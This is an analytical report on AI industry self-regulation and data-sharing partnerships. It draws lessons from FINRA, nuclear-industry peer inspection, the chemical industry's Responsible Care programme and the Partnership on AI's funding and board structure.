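# Self-regulatory organisations and data partnerships in AI safety: their record and their limits

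## What these bodies are and how to judge them

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a body that an industry runs or funds to set rules for its members. Some SROs are backed by statute and others only by agreement. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists securities, futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing among the fields in which the US Congress has used the model. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for their industry, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). All three build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

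A data partnership is an agreement by companies to share data, test results or threat information with each other or with outsiders. AI developers have such agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests their frontier models. Self-regulatory organisations and data partnerships overlap a good deal in practice, because enforcing a safety rule requires some information about what the company is doing.

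### Four forms, in order of legal force

The weakest form of self-regulation is a company's own pledge. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, covers all five. A company can rewrite its framework when it likes, but California has required large developers to publish one since January 2026, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules.

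In an industry association, several companies agree on common practices. The main example in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include most of the large developers. An association's only power is to make its code a condition of membership. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models once they are in use, points out that a self-regulatory body can bind its members but not a provider that stays out or someone who adapts an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download).

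A consortium that writes standards or tests produces something non-members can also use, such as AILuminate, a safety test built by an industry consortium. These standards have no legal force of their own, but customers can write them into contracts and legislatures can write them into law. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, observes that the European Union's AI Act already leaves much technical detail to private standards bodies where industry participants are the majority. A consortium may also accredit laboratories or appoint independent auditors. *Beyond Training* excludes such arrangements from its definition of self-regulation because they could supply the trusted verifier that a plain association lacks.

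The strongest form is an SRO with a government backstop, a public authority that can approve, overrule or enforce what the SRO does. Thomas, who wants Congress to create one for AI, lists three features: compulsory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency that can direct or veto the SRO's actions. The SRO's rules are legally binding on members, who can appeal its rulings to the agency and then to a federal court. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

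The Long-Term Stock Exchange, an existing SRO, has filed proposed standards with the SEC that would require annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The exchange's authority covers its broker members and the companies that list on it, according to its *Regulation Resources* page. This limits its power over companies, because a public company can choose which exchange to list on, and so which rules to accept, whereas a US broker has no alternative to FINRA.

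Lawyers tend to reserve the term SRO for bodies that a government agency oversees. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* describes SROs as made up of industry members and subject to agency oversight, yet holding significant power. The wider sense of the term also covers the body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, which would start without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Other schemes fall somewhere between a consortium and a supervised SRO. Under SB-813, a California bill pending in April 2026, a state commission would license private verifiers, and companies that chose to join and passed the verifiers' checks could gain some protection from lawsuits.

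### Why competitors form them

Companies in the same industry share a reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's study of the US chemical industry, cites industry polls in which most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. An accident at one plant therefore hurt every company, and a few poor performers could bring new regulation on all of them. Barnett and King report that scholars of self-regulation commonly think such institutions arise to restrain acts by single firms that might harm the whole industry. This would also explain why most industries don't regulate themselves. Nash, who surveyed the environmental codes of US trade associations, found them only in industries that citizens and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

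Expertise is another reason, and the one companies give most readily in public. Much of what a regulator would need to know about a frontier model (its training data, training methods and internal safety test results) is either a trade secret or the know-how of a few employees. Thomas adds that the technology changes faster than a legislature can amend a statute, so rules written for one generation of models need substantial revision for the next. People who work with the models every day can revise a test much sooner.

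Another motive for self-regulation is the wish for predictable rules. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. About a month after the Fable 5 shutdown, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to test models before release, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within a day. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* presents the plan as the industry's attempt to prevent another chaotic episode. Companies would also get fixed rules from a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued for in June.

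Finally, a common body may forestall a law. King and Lenox recount that the chemical industry's trade association, which traces its origins to 1872, began as a way to protect its members from harmful regulation. Several bills in Congress would make audits, incident reports and pre-release testing compulsory for AI developers, though none had passed by November 2026. An early industry code can also shape a law that does pass. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* warns that industry principles can become the norm and then the foundation of legislation without any democratic debate about them.

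This last motive is not in itself proof of bad faith. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* lists outside pressure, from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, among the things effective programmes use to discipline their members. A body that succeeds in making a law look unnecessary therefore also weakens the pressure that kept its members in line.

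### Free riding

A free rider is a firm that benefits from its industry's good name without paying to earn it. The temptation is strong, as in this invented example. Suppose five AI companies share one reputation. Thorough safety testing costs each of them $10 million a year, and each company that does it lowers the expected cost of a scandal by $4 million for every company, itself included. One company's testing is then worth $20 million to the five together, twice what it costs, but the company that paid gets only $4 million of that. The table gives one company's yearly result in millions of dollars, compared with a world in which nobody tests.

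| | The other four test | The other four do not |
|---|---|---|
| This company tests | +10 | −6 |
| This company does not test | +16 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, the company is $6 million better off without the testing. If all five reason this way, each gains nothing instead of the $10 million it would have gained had all five tested.

A fine of more than $6 million would change the company's decision, but only if the company could not escape it. In a voluntary association, it can resign and still collect its $16 million for as long as the other four carry on. So either membership must be worth more than $6 million a year, perhaps because customers insist on it, or the law must make it compulsory.

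Competition makes matters worse than the table suggests, because a company that tests for longer releases later and may lose customers and investors to a faster rival. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas argues that compulsory membership would remove the problem, since every developer would face the same standard. But it would bind only the developers the law covers, and Thomas concedes that no blocking technique will stop a determined user from reaching a foreign model.

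If one of the five companies is so large that its own testing saves it $12 million, it will test even when nobody else does. King and Lenox, who draw on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, suggest that the chemical company Du Pont was in roughly this position. An industry with a few dominant firms, such as frontier AI at present, may therefore sustain some common effort without penalties.

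Members of the organisation can also be free riders. King and Lenox describe two ways this happens. Firms with poor records may join to hide among better ones, and firms of any kind may adopt the code on paper without doing the work. Membership then becomes a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad firms look alike and lets a careless firm say, after an accident, that it followed accepted practice.

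Many economists hold that self-regulation fails without explicit penalties. Other scholars expect much of its effect to come from softer forces, such as embarrassment in front of fellow chief executives, new professional norms and the spread of useful methods. King and Lenox tested the two views in the chemical industry and concluded that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions.

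### Regulatory capture

Free riding leaves good rules unfollowed, while regulatory capture makes the rules themselves worse because the rule-maker serves the firms it ought to control. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper wary of hasty AI legislation, quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that definition, almost any supervised SRO with industry votes would count as captured from the start. *Brainrot* (2026) defines capture more narrowly, as regulation turning away from the public interest and towards the interests of specific groups. The narrower definition is more useful for judging an SRO, since we already know that industry helps shape its rules.

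Regulatory capture usually happens because officials who know they lack technical knowledge ask the people who have it, and those people work for the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially prone to this because the technology moves fast, the companies know far more than the regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The companies' expertise makes self-regulation attractive, but it also makes it risky.

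Captured rules can be too weak, or strict in ways that hurt only newcomers. Thomas thinks the danger to newcomers is smaller in AI than among small brokers, because a company that can spend billions of dollars on computing power can afford to comply. This answers the worry about cost, but other problems remain. In Thomas's design, foreign developers and companies that deploy open-weight models would have to obey rules they had no vote on, and an incumbent could favour a requirement simply because its products already meet it.

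An SRO can also drift the other way, towards state control. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the SEC has become more involved over time in the decisions of the private bodies it supervises, so that the government increasingly determines the rules. A government backstop strong enough to prevent capture by industry may leave little self-regulation.

### Three kinds of data sharing

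The information that rivals share is mostly warnings. For example, a company that discovers a new trick for getting past a model's safeguards may tell its competitors before attackers try it on them. The recipients benefit, but the sender spends time and may give away a secret, so the arithmetic of the five companies applies again. Competitors that coordinate also face antitrust risk. Outsiders seldom see what the companies share, often for good reason, because a detailed public warning would teach attackers the trick.

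Companies submit their models to a common test so that others can compare the results. The test questions need more protection than the companies' secrets do, because a developer that has the questions can train a model to pass. Who chose the questions also matters a lot, because even a carefully run test can leave out the most important danger.

Opening internal data to outside researchers can reveal things that no standard test looks for. It also leaves the company with the most control, since the company usually picks the records and the researchers, and may set conditions on what they publish. The argument for such access starts from the smoke screen. King and Lenox compare it to the "market for lemons", the economist's example of a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad and honest sellers get no reward for quality, and they propose informed outsiders as the remedy.

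### Five questions to ask of any such body

One way to judge a body is by who funds it. A company that supplies a third of the budget can threaten to leave and withdraw its money. But industry money can help a body hire skilled staff. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, far more than a civil service salary. Thomas would raise the money through a levy on providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer would gain much influence through its contribution.

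Whoever votes in a self-regulatory body decides what counts as a violation and often who counts as a member. Thomas first proposed a board seat for every member firm, but three months later preferred elected industry seats because they would make it harder for a single firm to push through rules that suit only itself. The later design also gives independent members a majority. That majority is worth little if the companies alone choose the independent members, so the method of appointment deserves as much attention as the number of seats.

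It also matters who sees the data. If members assess themselves, the body knows only what they choose to report, and a firm that skips the work can go unnoticed for years. More successful programmes often bring in third parties to check compliance, according to the Tuck School of Business. For AI, that would mean an external auditor, a person or firm outside the developer that checks its safety claims and has access to more than the finished model. Thomas wants examiners to look at the choice of training data, the training itself and the monitoring after release.

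*What a body publishes* determines whether anyone outside its membership can apply pressure. Customers, investors and legislators can act on a list of firms that failed a test, but not on an assurance that members are making progress. Some secrecy is justified, because tests for biological or cyber dangers can involve material that only people with a security clearance should see. But a body can keep a test's contents confidential and still publish who took it and who passed.

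The last question is *what happens to a member that breaks a rule*. Antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors may impose on one another, so a voluntary body may have no penalty stronger than expulsion, which matters only if membership was valuable. Expulsion can be severe when a statute backs the body. The Cato Institute notes that expulsion from FINRA may amount to exclusion from the securities industry for most brokers. Penalties between a private reprimand and exclusion include extra tests, closer monitoring, fines and the suspension of a model. If a body has never used any of these, its members have little reason to expect that it will.

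## Three older self-regulators: brokers, nuclear plants and chemical firms

The self-regulators of brokers, nuclear plants and chemical firms all have longer records than any AI body. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, punishes hundreds of firms and brokers every year, according to *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), a press release from the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that wants the courts to stop this enforcement. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies mainly on inspections by fellow engineers and on embarrassment. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, expelled no members for poor performance in roughly its first ten years.

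### How FINRA works

With few exceptions, a firm that wants to sell securities to the US public has to join FINRA. Smith (2026), FINRA's head of complex investigations, told Congress that most of the country's broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) are members. InvestmentNews, a trade publication, puts the number of members at more than 3,200. FINRA took its present form in 2007, but its main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, began in 1939 as a private association.

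Member firms fund FINRA, which had net income of $99 million in 2024. It has so many members that few could hurt its budget much by leaving, and a firm that left would also have to give up its business.

Public governors must outnumber industry representatives on the board, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The article also reports a worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors' own conflicts of interest change over time and the board's attention can move away from the public's priorities. The chairman in 2026, Scott Curtis, was also chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, which has a large brokerage business.

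FINRA drafts its rules and the SEC approves them. The SEC can also add to or delete any FINRA rule at any time, as Judge Beryl Howell stressed in an April 2026 ruling covered in Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. FINRA's staff examine member firms, monitor trading and run BrokerCheck, a public database of brokers' records.

The disciplinary steps are easiest to follow in a real case, that of Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* gives the history:

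1. In 2019 FINRA filed a complaint alleging that Alpine had charged unreasonable fees, traded without authorisation and misused customers' assets.
2. In March 2022 a FINRA hearing panel found against the firm. It imposed a permanent bar, ordered Alpine to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and told it to stop the practices.
3. Alpine appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeals body, which upheld the findings in part and expelled the firm.
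4. A firm that loses there can appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal court of appeals.

FINRA can also bar individual brokers from the industry, a penalty some call professional "capital punishment". Tierney (2024), in *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars*, studied these bars using BrokerCheck data and found that in disciplinary cases FINRA has given priority to barring brokers who were openly dishonest or harmed investors.

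The process can be very slow. FINRA took four years to investigate Frank Black and his North Carolina firm and sanction them a little over $70,000. The SEC then took four years to decide the appeal, and a partial rehearing and second appeal took two more. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which reports these figures, has filed a brief supporting Black, but the dates do not depend on its legal argument. They suggest that a government backstop can make a penalty slower as well as more forceful.

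### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

In October 2022 Alpine sued in federal court, claiming that FINRA's structure violates the US constitution. *Piecing Alpine Together*, a commentary by the law firm Carlton Fields, sets out the argument that FINRA is either a private body with too much government power or a part of the government whose officers were not appointed as the constitution requires.

In April 2023 FINRA began a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine. It had concluded that the firm had violated the panel's order more than 35,000 times by charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine this way unless the SEC reviewed the decision first. FINRA changed its rules accordingly.

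The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. The Trump administration had urged it to decline but did not defend FINRA's structure, as Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* points out. The administration argued only that the case was at too early a stage to be a good one for deciding such a large question.

The wider claims went back to Judge Howell, who dismissed them on 23 April 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026), Howell rejected seven of the eight and ruled that the last, which concerns the right to a jury trial, belonged in a court of appeals. The main reason was that the SEC can review and reverse almost everything FINRA does. On this view, FINRA's powers are lawful, even though it is a private body, because a public body oversees it. Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal.

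Whether that review is meaningful is disputed. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in similar cases, told Financial Planning that it is "symbolic at best", because the SEC works from a record produced by FINRA's own proceedings. An ordinary court would give the accused far more chance to introduce their own evidence.

Other challenges continue. Black's case was before the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, in July 2026. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reported that in October a broker asked the Supreme Court to rule on FINRA's power to impose fines through its own disciplinary procedure. Challengers are encouraged by a 2024 Supreme Court decision that limited the SEC's use of in-house judges in fraud cases.

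Several AI companies want to copy FINRA, but under the Alpine rulings so far, a body that can shut a firm out of its market must have a government agency review that decision before it takes effect. A purely voluntary association mostly avoids this problem because it can exclude a firm only from its own membership.

### Failures in finance, and FINRA's defence

Congress widened the SEC's powers in 1975 because of gaps in self-regulation, according to the Cato Institute, which concedes that some of this growth in federal control was justified. A book chapter on FINRA, *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, is subtitled "not self-regulation after all".

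The 2008 financial crisis exposed a different weakness. Credit-rating agencies, which judge how safe a bond is, were paid by the companies that issued the bonds. The Council on Foreign Relations says this arrangement undermined public trust and calls it the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators. Rating agencies are not SROs, though, so the parallel concerns who pays and has little bearing on the rest of FINRA's design.

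Graham Steele, a senior fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, draws on finance to argue that an SRO could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, 2026). The institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) highlights the same point. Steele worries that policymakers, under pressure to act, will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

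FINRA's structure fits this argument fairly well, because FINRA is part of a larger system headed by the SEC. Steele's point is a stronger objection to a body with no agency above it. *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, a law review article written after the same crisis, calls for more self-regulation, through a new industry-wide regime aimed at systemic risk, the danger that one failure will spread through the financial system. This proposal is also a criticism of the existing bodies, since the new regime would have to be fundamentally different from them.

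Some critics would abolish FINRA. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) refers to an argument the outlet published a year earlier that SROs are opaque, unaccountable private bodies with powers that belong in government. Steele and these critics agree that private bodies should not hold unchecked public power, but they would presumably disagree about how much regulation should replace those bodies.

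FINRA defends self-regulation by appealing to practical knowledge. In a progress report on its current reforms, FINRA (2026) describes the input it receives as integral to fighting fraud and to keeping its standards in line with modern business practice. At its annual conference in May, where the benefits of self-regulation were a main theme, Curtis expressed firm belief in the model (FINRA, 2026). These views come from people with a stake in the answer, and although they are plausible about rule-writing, they are not evidence of how much misconduct FINRA prevents.

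### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania frightened the public and the owners of other nuclear plants. The owners saw that one firm's bad performance could destroy confidence in all of them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). Its author sits on the independent advisory board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Joseph Rees's standard book on the subject, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the owners' position.

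The plants also depended on one another financially. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, they in effect insure one another, according to Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power and has a very low opinion of the federal regulator. The industry set up INPO soon after the accident, with no law or executive order behind it, and the plants fund it themselves.

INPO relies mainly on peer inspection. Teams of experienced plant operators visit every US plant, and experts from each company, who know where problems tend to lie, inspect the others. The Los Angeles Times article warns that inspectors without this knowledge can do more harm than no inspection.

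INPO rates each plant after inspecting it. The rating is confidential, but the industry's chief executives learn how their plants compare. An executive with a badly rated plant has to face peers whose own companies would suffer from an accident there. Confidentiality probably helps plant staff speak openly about mistakes, but it also prevents people who live near the plant from learning its rating.

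INPO membership is legally voluntary, but Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If that is right, the need for insurance gives INPO much of the power that FINRA gets from compulsory membership, and a threat of expulsion would be serious. The claim comes from a single blog, so it deserves some caution.

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show its own assessment to the NRC, and that in one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. They also quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Los Angeles Times article emphasises that this division of labour lets INPO concentrate on finding problems and spreading lessons while the NRC handles punishment, so the two jobs do not interfere with each other.

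In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees judged the results a success. The publisher's summary describes an extraordinary transformation in the safety standards, operations and management of US plants after Three Mile Island. The model also spread, and a global counterpart now helps review nearly every reactor in the world.

Some people doubted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was willing to act against the industry. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, an attack on the NRC by the watchdog group POGO, collects complaints from inside the agency. In 1985 an NRC commissioner accused the commission's majority of open hostility to their own regulatory mission. In 1987 an NRC official objected that the agency "did not have to buckle to industry pressure".

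POGO's criticism complicates the usual explanation of INPO's success. If the NRC was as timid as these insiders thought, fear of it may have mattered less than Rees supposed, and money and shared reputation more. But a backstop may only have to act once or twice for the industry to take it seriously. The same commissioner said the NRC put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50-50. No such accident happened at a US plant in that time, but this is weak evidence for INPO, because by the NRC's own estimate the industry had about an even chance of avoiding one anyway.

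An AI version of INPO would face a problem of trust. Nuclear operators can lend engineers to inspect another company's plant without revealing much. The Los Angeles Times article acknowledges that few AI companies would want to lend key employees or risk their intellectual property this way, and suggests instead hiring engineers who care about AI safety as permanent, well-paid reviewers.

### Chemicals: Responsible Care

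In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and alarmed the chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes that together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes set out what a company should do but let it choose its own targets. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox observe that a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each member company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check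 it. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Opinions of the programme differed from early on. *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, called it far-reaching and sophisticated but found collective action problems and other weaknesses. In 1997 an article Rees co-wrote named the nuclear and chemical industries as the best examples of self-regulation. King and Lenox then tested the chemical case with numbers.

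Their data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which US factories above a certain size must report their emissions. They used the years 1987 to 1996, which covered a few years before the programme began and several after. The sample held 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They compared the participants with the rest of the chemical industry.

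Some chemicals can do far more harm per pound than others, so King and Lenox weighted each by toxicity. Each weight is the inverse of the federal threshold for reporting an accidental spill, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that releases 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol in a year would score 10 for the arsenic and 1 for the alcohol, for a total of 11.

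Large plants naturally emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each year and each branch of the industry, King and Lenox therefore estimated the emissions one would expect from a plant of a given size:

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here E* is the expected total, s is the size of the plant, and the other three terms are numbers fitted to the data. A plant's score is its actual total minus E*, put on a common scale. If the imaginary plant's expected total were 8, it would be 3 above expectation, and so dirtier than its peers. A company's score is the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more. Because the score is relative, a company can cut its emissions and still get a worse score if its competitors cut theirs faster.

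The companies that joined were larger, better known and more concentrated on chemicals than those that stayed out. They also polluted more for their size and sector. This would fit companies with poor records joining to shield themselves from scrutiny, but also those with the most to learn joining to get help.

Once in Responsible Care, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in the simpler analysis, but not in a stricter one that allowed for lasting differences between individual companies or plants. The stricter analysis could estimate the programme's effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it rested on little data. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about the claim that Responsible Care made its members worse. They are more confident that it did not make members improve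 faster than non-members.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years. The rate of improvement rose after 1990 because companies outside the programme improved faster, while members improved at no more than their earlier rate. One possible explanation is that membership eased the pressure on members and directed public attention to the other companies.

The results may also have innocent explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirty at the start and left them less room for improvement than the figures suggest. The study also covers only emissions, while several of the codes dealt with matters such as accidents and transport. Its models explain very little of the variation between companies, partly because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment and then stay flat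 for years.

The association later tightened the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, found the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable for a scheme that may have begun as a defensive move. King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox's study with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

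Outside checks fix the most obvious weakness, which is that members grade themselves, but they don't necessarily cut pollution. An auditor who certifies a management system confirms that the company follows certain procedures, and a company can follow them without emitting less. The emissions data in the 2000 study end in 1996, too early to show whether outside checks reduced emissions. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) drew on that study and two later ones and still listed free riding, by both members and outsiders, among the challenges for self-regulation.

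### What the stronger cases had in common

The table compares the three bodies on the five questions. Responsible Care appears as it was before outside verification.

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Brokerage firms | Nuclear plants | Chemical companies |
| Who votes | A board with more public than industry governors | The industry, with an outside advisory board | A board of chemical executives |
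| Who sees the data | FINRA's examiners and the SEC | Inspectors from other plants | The company itself |
| What outsiders can see | Brokers' disciplinary records | Very little | Emissions, through a federal register |
| What happens to a rule-breaker | Fines, bars or expulsion | Pressure from peers, and sometimes a report to the NRC | An offer of help |

Industry funded all three bodies, so funding does not distinguish the two stronger cases from the weaker one. Publication alone doesn't either. INPO keeps its ratings secret and has the best reputation of the three, while anyone could look up a chemical plant's emissions.

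A clearer difference is that competent people from outside the company examined what FINRA's and INPO's members were doing. King and Lenox recommend "informed outsiders" for this job, who might also need to impose penalties. These outsiders must know enough to judge a company and have nothing to gain from judging it unfairly. They could be a government agency, an independent certifier or perhaps the press. INPO's inspectors have the knowledge but come from the same industry, and the NRC provided the independence they lacked.

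Members of the stronger self-regulators also had more to lose if they left or were expelled. A broker that FINRA expels loses its business, and a nuclear plant outside INPO might lose its insurance. A chemical company could leave its association and go on selling chemicals. Nash points out that companies can enjoy much of what a trade association's lobbying achieves without belonging to it.

Nuclear power had two further advantages that an AI body could not simply adopt. It had fewer companies to organise than the chemical industry, and government regulation limited competition between them. A company could therefore shut down a plant for repairs without fearing that it would permanently lose customers to a rival. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they are not protected from competition.

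Three industries are too few to show which of these conditions explain the difference between nuclear power and chemicals. The two industries differed in all of them, so the effect of penalties can't be separated from that of a small membership or weak competition. King and Lenox present the need for penalties from outsiders as a hypothesis, and they note that their study is a single case.

How much INPO and FINRA themselves contributed is just as uncertain. INPO inspects every US plant and FINRA covers most brokers, so there is no good comparison group of non-members. Nuclear plants might have become safer after 1979 anyway, through new federal rules or the owners' fear of another accident. Responsible Care could be put to a statistical test, and fail it, because many chemical companies stayed out and could be compared with its members. The case for INPO and FINRA, the two stronger bodies,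 rests on history and expert judgement, which is a less demanding test.

Even the chemical study was possible only because federal law made factories report their emissions in pounds. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is probably one of them for now. The Council on Foreign Relations article finds no settled science for assessing frontier models, and without an agreed measure, nobody could tell whether members of an AI body were improving faster than companies outside it.

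## The Partnership on AI: companies and civil society in one body

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology firms founded in 2016, gave half its board seats to people from outside the companies. Chemical executives ran Responsible Care, where the industry's critics had no vote, and the Frontier Model Forum admits only companies. The Partnership writes guidance on developing and using AI responsibly but cannot force anyone to follow it. Its record shows how much seats for civil society can achieve without a government backstop.

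### Founding

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. They promised research and best practices on matters such as fairness, privacy and reliability, and said it did not intend to lobby governments. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, thought it was meant at least partly to calm public fears about AI. This fits the usual account of why industries regulate themselves.

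Apple joined in January 2017, and six directors from outside the founding companies joined the board at the same time. They included the head of a state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, a MacArthur Foundation officer and a Berkeley professor (Ravipati, 2017, *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board*). Another was Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic. OpenAI counted as an outsider because it was still a nonprofit.

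The Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* credits these six with turning a group led by company researchers into one that represented several parts of society. Nearly two dozen more members, both companies and campaign groups, joined in May 2017, according to Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017). By 2020 the partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit or civic groups.

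### Who pays

Companies provided 53% of the Partnership's income in 2025 and philanthropy the other 47% (Partnership on AI, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). In 2024, companies provided 80%, philanthropy 14% and other sources 6% (Partnership on AI, *2024 Annual Report*, 2025).

The companies' share appears to have fallen, but the 2024 report gives the same three percentages for the Partnership's income and its spending, so one set may be a misprint. The tax filing for that year partly supports the income figures. Donations made up about 93% of income, close to the 94% that the annual report attributes to companies and philanthropy together, but the filing does not separate the two.

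The filing does show how much the Partnership depends on large donors. US charities have to calculate how much of their support comes from the part of each donor's gifts above a threshold of 2% of total support over five years. For the Partnership, that threshold was about $700,000 per donor from 2020 to 2024. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) reports $33.3 million in donations over those years, of which $15.0 million was above the threshold. Large donors therefore gave more than 45% of the money, since the $15.0 million excludes the first $700,000 from each of them. Some of these donors may be foundations.

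The Partnership is a small organisation, with 28 employees and an income of $9.0 million in 2024, about a tenth of FINRA's surplus that year. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a page of figures from the Partnership's tax filings, shows income of $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018 combined and spending of only $3.8 million. The Partnership then ran a deficit in each of the next five years, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million before a small surplus in 2024. Its shrinking reserves made it more vulnerable to the loss of a large donor.

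To limit the companies' influence, the Partnership accepts their main contributions only as general support. A company cannot pay for a particular project, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. This makes it harder to buy a conclusion, but a company can still stop giving if it dislikes the work as a whole.

Foundations give general support too. The MacArthur Foundation awarded $800,000 over two and a half years in 2020, and in May 2026 Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders, gave $500,000, according to Partnership on AI (2026). More such grants would make the Partnership less dependent on companies, although foundations have their own priorities. A MacArthur officer was vice-chair of the Partnership's board when the foundation made the 2020 grant.

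### Who votes

The Partnership's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations. Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, a staff and board list that predates some changes in 2025, names 18 directors. Nine came from companies: Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine came from universities, foundations, research institutes, the ACLU and the BBC. This count includes OpenAI among the companies, although it held one of the non-company seats in 2017.

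The 2025 board changes kept the balance between companies and civil society. The Partnership on AI replaced its directors from DeepMind and IBM with others from the same companies, and it replaced a law professor with the founder of The Why Not Lab, who campaigns for workers' rights.

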